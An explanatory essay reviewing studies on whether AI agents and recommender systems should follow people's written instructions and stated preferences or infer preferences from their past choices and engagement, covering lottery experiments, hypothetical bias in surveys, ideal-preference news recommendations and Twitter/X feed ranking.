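Dana and Eli could each write instructions for an assistant describing what they want from an answer. The assistant could also infer what they want from the answers they picked in the past. AI agents, which act on a person's behalf, can use the same two sources. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveler who asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent might buy a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover, which the traveler never thought to rule out. With a record of earlier bookings, it might have inferred that the traveler avoids long layovers.

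### Two agents for each person

Ellis and Huang compared written instructions with past choices in an experiment with lotteries. They recruited US adults online and analyzed answers from 267 of them. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries. The screen showed figures such as the average payment and the highest prize. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them from similar pairs. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the page. Next, they decided whether an agent should get their choices or their instructions. Finally, they made 13 new choices.

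For each person, Ellis and Huang set up two agents, both running on Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time. The choice agent received the person's 13 earlier choices, and the instruction agent received only the written instructions. Each agent's match rate was the share of the person's new choices that it predicted correctly.

Everyone earned $5 plus the outcome of one lottery. To pick that lottery, a computer drew one of four sets of 13 decisions:

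- the choice agent's decisions
- the instruction agent's decisions
- the decisions of whichever agent the participant had picked
- the participant's own new choices

It then drew one decision from the set and played the chosen lottery for real money. Someone who wrote careless instructions therefore had a one-in-four chance of being paid according to them, or one in two if they had also picked the instruction agent. Participants did not know that their new choices would serve as the benchmark, so they had no reason to match those choices to what they had written.

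Ellis and Huang left out six people whose instructions were useless, such as "select A," and 23 who had pasted in text. Leaving out the six probably made instructions look slightly better than they would in ordinary use.

### An Allais-type reversal

Six of the 13 pairs tested for reversals of a kind that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. The probabilities below come from the experiment, but the prizes are invented:

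| Question | Safer lottery | Riskier lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Full odds | $10 for certain | 80% chance of $14 |
| A quarter of those odds | 25% chance of $10 | 20% chance of $14 |

In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, a lottery's value is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, someone should take the certain $10 when u($10) is greater than 0.8 × u($14). In the bottom row, they should take the safer lottery when 0.25 × u($10) is greater than 0.2 × u($14). That is the same condition with both sides divided by four, so anyone who picks the safer lottery in one row should pick it in the other. Many people instead take the certain $10 but choose the 20% chance of $14 in the bottom row, which economists call the common ratio effect.

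A participant who has noticed this habit could easily describe it as "take a sure thing if there is one, otherwise go for the bigger prize." But a participant who hasn't noticed it might write "avoid risk," and an agent following that instruction would get the bottom row wrong.

*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) explains that a single reversal can also be an accident. Suppose someone's preferences fit the theory perfectly, but their choices contain random error that follows the same logistic function as the Bradley–Terry formula. If they pick the certain $10 80% of the time, they pick the 25% chance of $10 only 59% of the time, because the difference in utility is a quarter as large. This person shows the common ratio effect in 33% of attempts and the opposite reversal in 12%.

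Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend a stricter test, which counts a reversal only if the more frequent choice changes from one question to the other. Under this test, 41% of 143 earlier studies still showed the common ratio effect and 7% showed its opposite. The effect is too common to be only noise, but Ellis and Huang's participants answered each question only once, so nobody can tell whether a particular person's reversal was a habit or a mistake.

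### A gap of three percentage points

| What the agent received | Match with new choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two earlier choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |

The choice agent did better than the instruction agent by three percentage points, which means it matched about 0.4 more choices per 13 questions. The difference is statistically significant (p < 0.001) but small. It looks larger beside the gains over an agent that had no information about the person, which matched 65% of choices. Instructions raised that figure by six points and past choices raised it by nine.

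Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions when they came from the hard questions or the ones that tested for reversals, but not when they came from the easy questions, probably because nearly everyone gives the same answer to an easy question. One easy question, for example, offered two lotteries, one of which was better in every respect.

The language model was not essential to this result. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model of risk-taking to each person's 13 choices. That model matched 75% of the new choices, and the difference between its accuracy and the choice agent's could be due to chance.

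The experiment does not show how close any of these figures comes to the best possible score. Its new questions were variations on the old ones, not exact repeats, so it did not measure how often participants would make the same choice twice. Five of the original questions came from an experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva, which Echenique and Tserenjigmid cite as evidence that people choose differently in apparently identical situations.

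### Putting preferences into words

Instructions could have done worse than past choices because text conveys attitudes to risk poorly, or because people didn't write the right text. To find out which, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each person's 13 choices and the same writing task. An agent that received only Claude's description matched 73% of new choices, which was significantly better than an agent given the person's own instructions and statistically indistinguishable from one given the choices. A written description can therefore contain nearly all the useful information in the choices, and the difficulty was largely in writing it.

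People's instructions averaged 239 characters, or about 40 words, while Claude's averaged 1,546 characters. People used "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, and Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did.

The instructions were short, so another possible explanation is that people could have written more but didn't bother. They had some money at stake, but many may have felt that 40 words were enough, or not known what an agent would need. The experiment can't separate inability from lack of effort. Developers who want better instructions would need to know which it was, because higher pay may elicit more effort, but people who can't find the words may need examples or questions.

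When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the descriptions it wrote gave a match rate of 71%, no better than the descriptions people wrote themselves. With Claude's descriptions, its match rate was 74%.

Ellis and Huang also report that the difference between a person's two agents shrinks as the person's instructions become more similar to Claude's, though by less than their phrase "essentially closes" implies. The predicted difference in either direction falls from 16 points when the texts have nothing in common to about 8 points when they are equivalent in meaning, and similarity explains only 1.3% of the variation between people.

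The task was also hard because participants had to write general rules for questions they hadn't seen. Chen and Zheng found that specific requests predicted people's ratings of AI responses, while general priorities did not, which suggests that people might do better with a narrower task. If the agent had asked about layovers, the traveler could probably have easily written "no layover over four hours."

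A developer could also have a model draft the instructions from past choices and ask the person to correct them. Few people could tell what an agent would conclude from a list of 13 lottery choices, but a person could read "you accept a lower average payment to avoid ending up with nothing" and object if it was wrong. Ellis and Huang didn't test whether such corrections would raise the match rate.

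### Which people did better with choices?

The choice agent did better for 46% of participants and the instruction agent for 28%, with ties for the rest. Luck could have produced most of this apparent difference between people. The two agents disagreed on 25% of questions, and because each question had only two options, one agent was right each time they disagreed. Given the choice agent's three-point lead, it alone was right on about 14% of all questions and the instruction agent alone on about 11%. If every participant had faced these odds on each of 13 questions, the choice agent would have been ahead for 47% of people and the instruction agent for 31% by chance.

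Allais-type reversals are better evidence that people really differ. Ellis and Huang counted up to four per person in the first 13 choices. Among people with none, the two agents did about equally well. Each additional reversal was associated with a drop of 4.1 points in the instruction agent's match rate and 2.6 points in the choice agent's, so the choice agent's predicted lead for people with four reversals was about seven points. Random answering probably doesn't explain this, because it would pull both agents toward 50% and shrink the gap. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people's preferences have more parts, which are harder to describe but still affect each choice.

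People were poor at picking the better agent for themselves. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that did better, not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the reason may be that luck decided so many of the contests. Picking the choice agent for every participant would have been right only 62% of the time. But participants also misjudged the agents. Those who picked the instruction agent expected it to do better, but on average it did worse for them. Those who picked the choice agent were right that it was better on average but greatly overestimated its lead.

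### The next choice or the endorsed one

The match rate measures how well an agent predicts what a person will choose next, which is what a developer needs if the agent's job is to do what the person would have done. It doesn't show which agent people would endorse, because nobody showed participants the disputed decisions or let them revise anything.

A participant might write "always take the higher average payment," then choose a certain $10 over an 80% chance of $14, which is worth $11.20 on average. The choice agent might predict this and score a point, while the instruction agent would lose a point for following the instruction. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people who saw that a choice broke a rule they had selected changed the choice about half the time. The instruction agent may therefore have lost points for some answers that participants would have preferred on reflection,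 and it may also have followed some instructions that they would have withdrawn.

The method also favored past choices because it used them to predict very similar choices. Outside the laboratory, the record may contain habits that a person wants to break. A traveler who has taken the cheapest overnight flight for years and has decided never to do it again can say so in an instruction, but the past bookings don't show that decision.

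A developer who gives an agent both written instructions and a record of past choices has to decide what the agent should do when they conflict, or leave that decision to the model. Ellis and Huang found that Claude followed the instructions in 67% of conflicts and GPT-5.4 in 49%. They think the companies' training methods may explain the difference, but didn't test this. The instructions were wrong slightly more often than the past choices when used to predict what users would choose. Many users would still want an agent to favor the instructions, since they wrote them to be followed.

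Ellis and Huang could have tested which agent people endorse by showing each participant the questions on which the agents disagreed, with both lotteries and the relevant instruction, and asking which decision they wanted to keep. This would have been a short addition to the experiment, because the agents disagreed on a quarter of the 13 questions, or roughly three per person and about 870 across the 267 participants.

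### Reported importance and inferred weights

People can also describe their preferences by saying how much each consideration matters to them. *Moral Change or Noise?* compared such reports with weights inferred from choices about who should receive a kidney. In each of up to five sessions, participants judged 60 pairs of invented patients who differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependents and years of life to be gained. The 132 people who completed all five sessions then scored how much each feature had influenced them and ranked the features. They could also describe their strategy in words. The researchers estimated each feature's weight from its effect on the predictions of a statistical model fitted to the person's choices.

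For scores, the mismatch was largest among people who gave the most consistent answers to repeated pairs, though the differences between groups were only borderline significant (p = 0.05). For rankings, the groups didn't differ detectably. The format may be responsible, since someone can give all eight features a high score but can rank only one first. If so, a developer will learn more about what matters to users by asking for a ranking than by asking for separate scores.

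A person's report can be true even if it doesn't match the weights inferred from their choices. Someone might always give the kidney to the patient with more years to gain and consider dependents only to break a tie. Few pairs would be tied, so the inferred weight on dependents would be close to zero. The person could still truthfully say that dependents matter. A model without that feature would have to guess on the ties and would get about half of them wrong.

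The same study found that inferred weights can go out of date. People changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. For the 153 people whose answers and inferred weights were both unstable, models trained on one session usually made more errors the later the session they were tested on. The sessions were about two days apart on average. Ellis and Huang's whole experiment took 27 minutes on average, so their choice agent used very recent choices. Neither study tested whether written instructions stay accurate for longer than inferred weights.

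Choices alone also don't explain why someone's weights changed. Many participants came to rely more on the feature they already used most. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. A developer would want to use the new weights in the first case and the old ones in the second.

### What people say they would pay

The kidney choices had no consequences for anyone, whereas Ellis and Huang's participants could lose money by writing poor instructions. People tend to overstate what they would pay for a product when nothing is at stake, which economists call hypothetical bias.

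*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 studies that measured both stated and actual willingness to pay for the same product or service. The stated amount was 21% higher on average, and the gap was wider for expensive products. An earlier review of 28 studies, *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005), found a median ratio of stated to actual value of 1.35, with some ratios far higher. A few extreme results can make the average misleading. If nine surveys overstate payment by 35% and a tenth overstates it tenfold, the average ratio is 2.2, and a company that divided every survey answer by 2.2 would usually set its price too low.

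Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods of measuring what people would pay for a product overstated the amount by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did. In these indirect methods, people choose repeatedly among products with different features and prices, and researchers use the choices to calculate what each person would pay. Many marketing researchers prefer this approach and believe that asking people directly for a price is the worst method. Picking a product in a survey looks like observed behavior, but it is partly a self-report because nobody has to pay for the product or live with it. The same is true of an annotator's choice between two replies.

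Surveys about hypothetical choices may be better at identifying who will accept an offer than who will decline it. *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) pooled 10 studies that compared predictions from such surveys with real decisions about health products and services. The predictions were right for 89% of people who opted in and 52% of those who didn't. If 100 of 200 people accept a vaccine, a survey with this accuracy would predict that 137 will, including 48 who don't. A developer who asks users whether they would switch on a bedtime reminder might overestimate demand in the same way.

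Penn and Hu (2018) reviewed 131 studies in their meta-analysis *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* and found that researchers can reduce hypothetical bias by warning people about it beforehand, telling them that their answers will have consequences, or asking them afterward how certain they are. Ellis and Huang's payment scheme gave answers real consequences, so hypothetical bias is unlikely to explain the gap between their two agents.

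The "actual" payments in this research often come from experiments rather than ordinary life. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues) reviews studies that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. In 39 of them, the realistic choices came from another experiment, in which choices had at least some real consequences. Only seven used choices that people made in ordinary life without knowing that anyone was observing them. The direction of the bias also varies. In travel surveys, for instance, people tend to say they would pay less to save time than they do in practice.

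Stated values and choices can disagree even when money is at stake, as in experiments where people choose one gamble but put a higher price on another. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen even when people's preferences stay the same. Someone who slightly prefers the safer gamble might choose it 60% of the time and price it higher 75% of the time, because choosing and pricing involve different amounts of random error. Once the researchers allowed for such errors, only 20% of 323 earlier experiments were clearly inconsistent with stable preferences.

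But that test is lenient. Other experiments had collected choices and prices from the same people, which let O'Donoghue and colleagues use a more powerful test that assumes a particular pattern of errors. It rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 data sets. Choices were more cautious than prices in roughly half of the data sets and less cautious in the others, so no single correction would convert one into the other. A developer whose users write one thing and choose another could ask them for both again to find out how much of the disagreement is noise.

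## News recommendations for actual and ideal preferences

Psychologists distinguish a person's actual preferences from their ideal preferences, which are the ones they would like to have. For example, a reader may be drawn to a celebrity's paternity scandal but wish they cared more about personal finance.

Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, give two possible reasons why people say one thing and do another. They may not understand what they want, in which case a recommender system should follow their behavior. Or they may be unhappy with their behavior, in which case following it will reinforce a habit they want to break. Ekstrand and Willemsen cite a talk in which Neil Hunt pointed out that Netflix's main measure, people watching movies, couldn't distinguish viewers who got value from the service from viewers who were addicted to it. *Recommended Selves* (2026),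 a philosophical paper, argues that behavior can't reveal what people want to want, and that a recommender meant to serve those wishes could hardly avoid asking about them.

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked people about their ideal preferences, then tested news recommendations based on the answers.

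### Two models trained on the same ratings

In a training study, 898 people looked at 52 social media posts of news articles. They rated how likely they were to read each article now and to save it for later. They also answered two questions on a 100-point scale: "How much do you ACTUALLY want to read this article?" and "How much would you IDEALLY want to read this article?"

The researchers picked ten articles to use as recommendations, based on how far apart people's actual and ideal ratings were. For each of the ten, they trained two random forests, models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. Both used the same 84 numbers, a person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of the other 42 articles. One predicted the person's actual rating of the article, and the other predicted the ideal rating.

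The predictions were off by about 25 points on average. Still, the article with the highest predicted rating was among the person's own top three of the ten at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

When the two models picked different articles for someone in the training study, the ideal model's pick had an average ideal rating of 65, compared with 50 for the actual model's pick. Their actual ratings were closer, averaging 57 for the actual model's pick and 52 for the ideal model's. The articles compared in the experiment therefore differed much more in ideal preference than in actual preference. A more accurate model of actual preferences might have given its picks a larger lead in clicks and enjoyment.

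### Who was compared, and why everyone read the article

In the main study, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles for reading now and saving for later. Nobody asked them what they actually or ideally wanted. The program then recommended one of the ten remaining articles to each person. Depending on the person's group, it was the one with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or a random one. Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than random ones on every measure.

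Khambatta and colleagues compared the actual and ideal groups using only the 2,504 people for whom the two models had picked different articles. Anyone for whom both models picked the same article would have received it in either group, so their answers can't be used to tell which model is better. Assuming that the three groups were equal in size, the 2,504 were about 58% of the people in the actual and ideal groups. A company would see a smaller average effect across all of its users, because the choice of model would make no difference to users for whom both models pick the same article. For example, a gain of 0.71 points among 58% of users is a gain of 0.41 points overall.

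Participants rated the recommendation and the company behind it, then chose between reading the recommended article and reading one picked at random from the ten. They all read the recommended article, whatever they chose.

The researchers had participants read an article whether or not they had chosen it, to keep the groups comparable. People who choose a finance article over something more fun may be unusually interested in finance, and would probably get more out of it than most readers. If only those people had read it, the ideal model would have looked better than it was. The drawback is that many participants read something they had declined, which rarely happens on a real feed. However, Khambatta and colleagues found that none of their significant results depended on whether people had chosen the article.

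### More enjoyable or more worthwhile

| Measure | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
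| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

These are averages on a 7-point scale, except for the choice and the payment. All the differences are statistically significant, but the gap in feeling better off is four times the gap in willingness to use the service again. Even the ideal group's score for feeling better off was slightly below the middle of the scale.

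The payment figures are hypothetical. The researchers counted any answer above $15 as $15, and almost half of the participants in an earlier pilot said they would pay nothing. Hypothetical bias probably inflated both averages, so a company shouldn't expect to collect $2.19 per person, although the ideal group might still be willing to pay more than the other group.

Khambatta and colleagues registered 11 predictions in advance, and 10 were right. They wrongly expected people in the actual group to be more willing to read similar articles in future. Among people who had declined their article but had to read it anyway, those in the ideal group were more willing. This hints that people may come to like worthwhile articles they would normally skip, but the researchers hadn't predicted this result.

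### A change of one word

Both models learned from self-reports rather than clicks. The inputs were people's statements about what they would read or save, and the targets were their answers to two survey questions. The choice to read the recommended article was the only behavior compared between the groups, and it wasn't used in training. The experiment therefore compares two questions as much as it compares words and behavior. A model trained on real clicks might have recommended the scandal even more often, since some people won't admit how much they want to read it, even when the survey question emphasizes "ACTUALLY" with capitals.

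The comparison of questions is useful to developers because the people, articles, inputs and type of model were all the same. Asking about "ideally" instead of "actually" changed the recommendation for more than half of the participants.

The experiment's models also predicted new participants' ideal preferences from other people's answers, which shows that a developer doesn't have to ask every user about their ideals. *Recommended Selves* is right that developers have to ask someone, but a sample may be enough.

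Social media companies have found the same sensitivity to wording. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop with experts from seven platforms and several universities. Participants had often found large differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also warned that "worth your time" is a low bar. Most people answer 4 or 5 out of 5, so the answers do little to separate good posts from very good ones.

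### When self-reports are checked against self-reports

The benefits of the ideal recommendations were also self-reported, so they exclude any that readers may have gained without noticing. When researchers use self-reports both to make a prediction and to check it, the answers can vary together because they were measured the same way, even if the things measured are unrelated. *A longitudinal psychological model of writing development* gives the standard name for this problem, common method bias.

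Suppose enjoying an article and benefiting from it are unrelated. On each question, half of the readers would honestly answer 2 and half would answer 4. But half of the readers are also generous and add two points to every answer. The two sets of answers will then have a correlation of 0.5, entirely because of this generosity. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* notes that this problem is greatest when people answer both questions on the same occasion, and that waiting months between questions reduces it but doesn't eliminate it.

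Random assignment spread generous raters about evenly between the groups, so they can't explain Khambatta and colleagues' results. But it doesn't remove bias toward particular articles. Suppose the finance article and the scandal benefit readers equally, but people rate the finance article half a point higher because it sounds like something a sensible person would benefit from. The same bias would raise its ideal rating in the training study. The ideal model would learn to recommend it, and readers would then report half a point more benefit than they received. The measured gap was 0.71, and the experiment can't show how much of it came from this bias.

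Each model did best on the questions that most resembled its own target. Wanting to read something is close to expecting to enjoy it, and ideally wanting to read something is close to thinking it would do you good. The results are good evidence that the models learned their targets, but weaker evidence that readers in the ideal group were better off.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to sound respectable by having people choose news for someone else. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The participants built an ideal feed for an invented person. These feeds used more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximize engagement, and the participants found the feeds they built more satisfying.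 However, people may pick more wholesome reading for others than they would want themselves. The researchers also excluded the four people in their survey who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

### Saying you will return and returning

Khambatta and colleagues asked people whether they would use the service again but didn't observe whether anyone did. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tested how well such answers predict behavior. Meta surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries right after showing them a video. Different users got different questions, and the researchers checked who came back the next day.

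| Information used to predict next-day return | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Past and same-day behavior, video details and demographics | 78.0% |
| The same, plus stated likelihood of returning for similar posts | 83.0% |
| The same, plus whether the video was worth their time | 78.0% |
| The same, plus whether it matched their interests | 78.2% |

This supports Khambatta and colleagues' use of intention to return, since stated intentions added information the behavioral record lacked. But it also makes their case to companies look weaker, because ideal recommendations had their smallest lead on intention to return. The lead was larger on time well spent, but the similar question about whether a video was worth people's time didn't help predict who came back.

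Predicting who will return is also easier than getting more people to return. When Bakhshi and colleagues ranked videos partly by users' predicted intention to return, sessions per user rose by 0.03% over 14 days. Reports of bad content fell by 1.4%. Bakhshi and colleagues say their results don't establish any longer-term value for users.

### Feeds people used for longer

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Khambatta and colleagues' 2023 experiment, or a long field test that compares actual with ideal preferences. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), by the builders of a live news recommender, says that almost no published research follows users' experience of recommender systems over time. Participants in the 2023 experiment judged only a single article, but a reader who welcomes one article about pensions might tire of the topic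 within a week.

The closest published test is small. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built and tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Users tell it what they want to see more of or avoid, and it adds and removes videos to match. It also prompts them to reconsider those wishes as they watch. Over ten days, 49% of the videos in eight people's feeds were ones they wanted to see, compared with 20% for seven people who had to update their wishes and adjust their feeds without prompting. The eight also spent 59% of their viewing time on wanted videos, so they did watch the kind of videos they asked for. Barua and colleagues call their results suggestive because the groups were small.

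Interviewing people about what they want doesn't always produce a feed they like better. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred an interview-based feed 40% of the time and a baseline feed 38% of the time. They felt more strongly, both for and against, about the interview-based feeds than about feeds they had specified in a structured form. Interview-based feeds may match some people's wishes very well and others' very poorly.

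Large companies have tested survey questions on many more people, but not questions about ideals. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts users' answers to "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Using it to help rank videos raised total engagement by 5.2% in a test with over 10 million users, and Meta reports better retention too. A fan of celebrity scandals could truthfully say that a scandal matches their interests, so the question is closer to asking about actual preferences than ideal ones. The test shows that a company can train on self-reports without losing engagement, but Khambatta and colleagues' ideal recommendations reduced clicks.

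Bakhshi and colleagues found that the same question about interests barely helped predict who would return. Both findings can be true, because one answer about one video is weak evidence of whether a person will come back tomorrow, whereas a ranking model changes many of the videos that person sees.

Effects on how people feel in general are much harder to find. The gap in feeling better off that Khambatta and colleagues found works out to about 0.37 standard deviations. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. The two results measure different things, since an article can leave someone feeling better off without changing how their life is going. Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a field experiment with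 feeds designed to benefit society. The feeds reduced polarization but had no significant effect on well-being, and they seem to have made the experience slightly worse. However, the designers chose those goals, and users' own ideals might have led to different feeds.

Short tests can also make worthwhile content look worse for engagement than it is. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube began showing fewer tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing some of the quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

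## What the Twitter feed selects and what its users say they want

Khambatta and colleagues' participants each judged one recommended article. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked people about the posts in a feed they already used. Twitter's main feed ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting, replying or lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with this feed than with one that listed the latest posts from accounts they followed. Milli and colleagues tested whether people also said they wanted the posts it selected.

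### Two feeds for each user

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten posts from each person's algorithmic feed and covered the screen so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these posts in random order. They could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

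For each post, participants said how the author seemed to feel, how the post made them feel and whether it was political. If it was, they also said which way it leaned and whether it expressed hostility toward the opposing side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, answering yes, indifferent or no.

The supplement to the preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), gives the percentages:

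| | Latest posts | Algorithm's posts |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All posts: unwanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political posts: wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political posts: unwanted | 16% | 22% |
| Political posts: author at least slightly angry | 52% | 62% |
| Political posts: hostile to the opposing side | 37% | 44% |

People rated the algorithm's posts 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the other feed's, but they rated its political posts 0.18 lower. The algorithm showed about the same number of political posts as the other feed, but picked ones that people wanted less. Since the overall rating still rose, people presumably liked its nonpolitical posts better.

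The researchers scored each answer as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, then averaged each user's answers about the latest posts. The standard deviation of these averages across users was about 0.36, so an effect of 0.06 standard deviations is about 0.02 points. That is equivalent to two posts in every hundred moving from "indifferent" to "yes." The drop for political posts is equivalent to six or seven in every hundred moving one step down the scale.

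The effects on anger were larger. Authors' anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher in the algorithm's posts, and 0.75 higher in its political posts. But these figures can also make the effects seem larger than they are, because averaging about ten posts per person evens out most of the variation between posts, which makes the standard deviation small. On the scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), 0.47 standard deviations is only 0.19 points. Measured against the spread of individual posts, the same increase would be about 0.21 standard deviations.

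Partisanship and hostility to the opposing side both rose by 0.24 standard deviations. The algorithm's posts also made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. These feelings may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the algorithm had no significant effect on hostility between parties over periods of up to three months.

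### How good is the comparison?

The order of the questions may have affected the ratings. Participants said whether a political post was hostile, and how it made them feel about each side, just before they said whether they wanted more like it. Someone who would normally enjoy an angry post might be less willing to ask for more after calling it hostile.

The list of latest posts is also only a rough guide to what people chose, because it favors accounts that post often. Reuters appeared 532 times in these lists and 14 times in the algorithmic feeds. Someone who follows Reuters may want to see the main news without wanting every headline.

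Some posts may have been in the algorithmic feed for reasons other than predicted engagement. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared in it 1,387 times, compared with 151 times among the latest posts. The newsletter Platformer had reported that Twitter changed its code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied.

The sample was younger than Twitter's users overall, and 77% of participants leaned left. For left-leaning participants, right-leaning posts made up 8% of political posts in the latest-posts list and 16% in the algorithmic feed. For right-leaning participants, left-leaning posts made up 21% of political posts in both.

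### Sorting the same posts by preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They pooled each person's posts from both feeds and kept the ten that the person rated highest on the last question, breaking ties at random. In another version, they subtracted half a point from hostile posts. A hostile post that someone wanted would then score 0.5, still above a post they were indifferent to, so the penalty only affected the order of posts that people had rated equally.

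The table compares each feed with the latest posts, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preference | Stated preference with hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the opposing side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing posts from the other side. This simulated feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's side, but attacks on the reader's opponents fell only from 34% of political posts in Twitter's feed to 33%. The hostility penalty reduced them to 17%, and people wanted the resulting posts just as much.

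The penalty could do this because many people had said yes to more than ten posts, and a three-option question can't show which of those they wanted most. A developer who ranks by such answers has to choose a rule for breaking ties, and that choice can matter a great deal. Demoting hostile posts may also do a company little harm. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and others in which it didn't reduce likes or shares on Twitter.

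On average, two or three posts appeared in both feeds, so the simulation had only about 18 different posts to choose from and left out about eight. Twitter could have chosen from vastly more. People had said yes to nearly two-thirds of posts, or roughly 11 of the 18, so the simulated feed did more to remove unwanted posts than to find the best ones. Users might have welcomed polite posts from the other side, but such posts may have been rare in the pool, since half of it came from an engagement ranking.

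Asking about posts one at a time can also miss what people want from a feed as a whole. When Kim and colleagues had young adults build news feeds, participants weighed the balance and diversity of perspectives across the feed. Someone could reject each of five posts from the other party and still want that party represented in the feed.

It is also possible that people would stand by their preference for their own side. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than other group loyalties. A developer could test this by showing users the filtered feed, telling them how many opposing posts the filter removed, and asking whether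 they wanted any back.

### Stated values and amplified posts

For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X (called Twitter until July 2023) in September and October 2024. They measured how important 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the preservation of nature, were to these users, rather than asking them about particular posts.

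A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each person followed and from the algorithmic "For You" feed. The researchers trained a language model on human judgments and used it to label the values in each post. Among posts from followed accounts, they then estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the For You feed, an effect they call amplification. Posts about following rules, a safe society, and tradition were amplified most. Posts about caring and concern for all people were less likely to appear.

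The researchers compared these results with each person's own ranking of the values. The table gives the correlations, which are negative where values that rank higher in one ranking tend to rank lower in the other.

| Own values compared with values in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
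| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Across all users, people's stated values had a weak negative correlation (−0.15) with amplified posts. In a repeat of the study, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

Replies may help explain the difference. People usually like and repost posts that fit their values, but they sometimes reply to disagree. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. If Democrats often reply to posts they oppose, the algorithm may learn to show them more such posts, which they then reply to as well.

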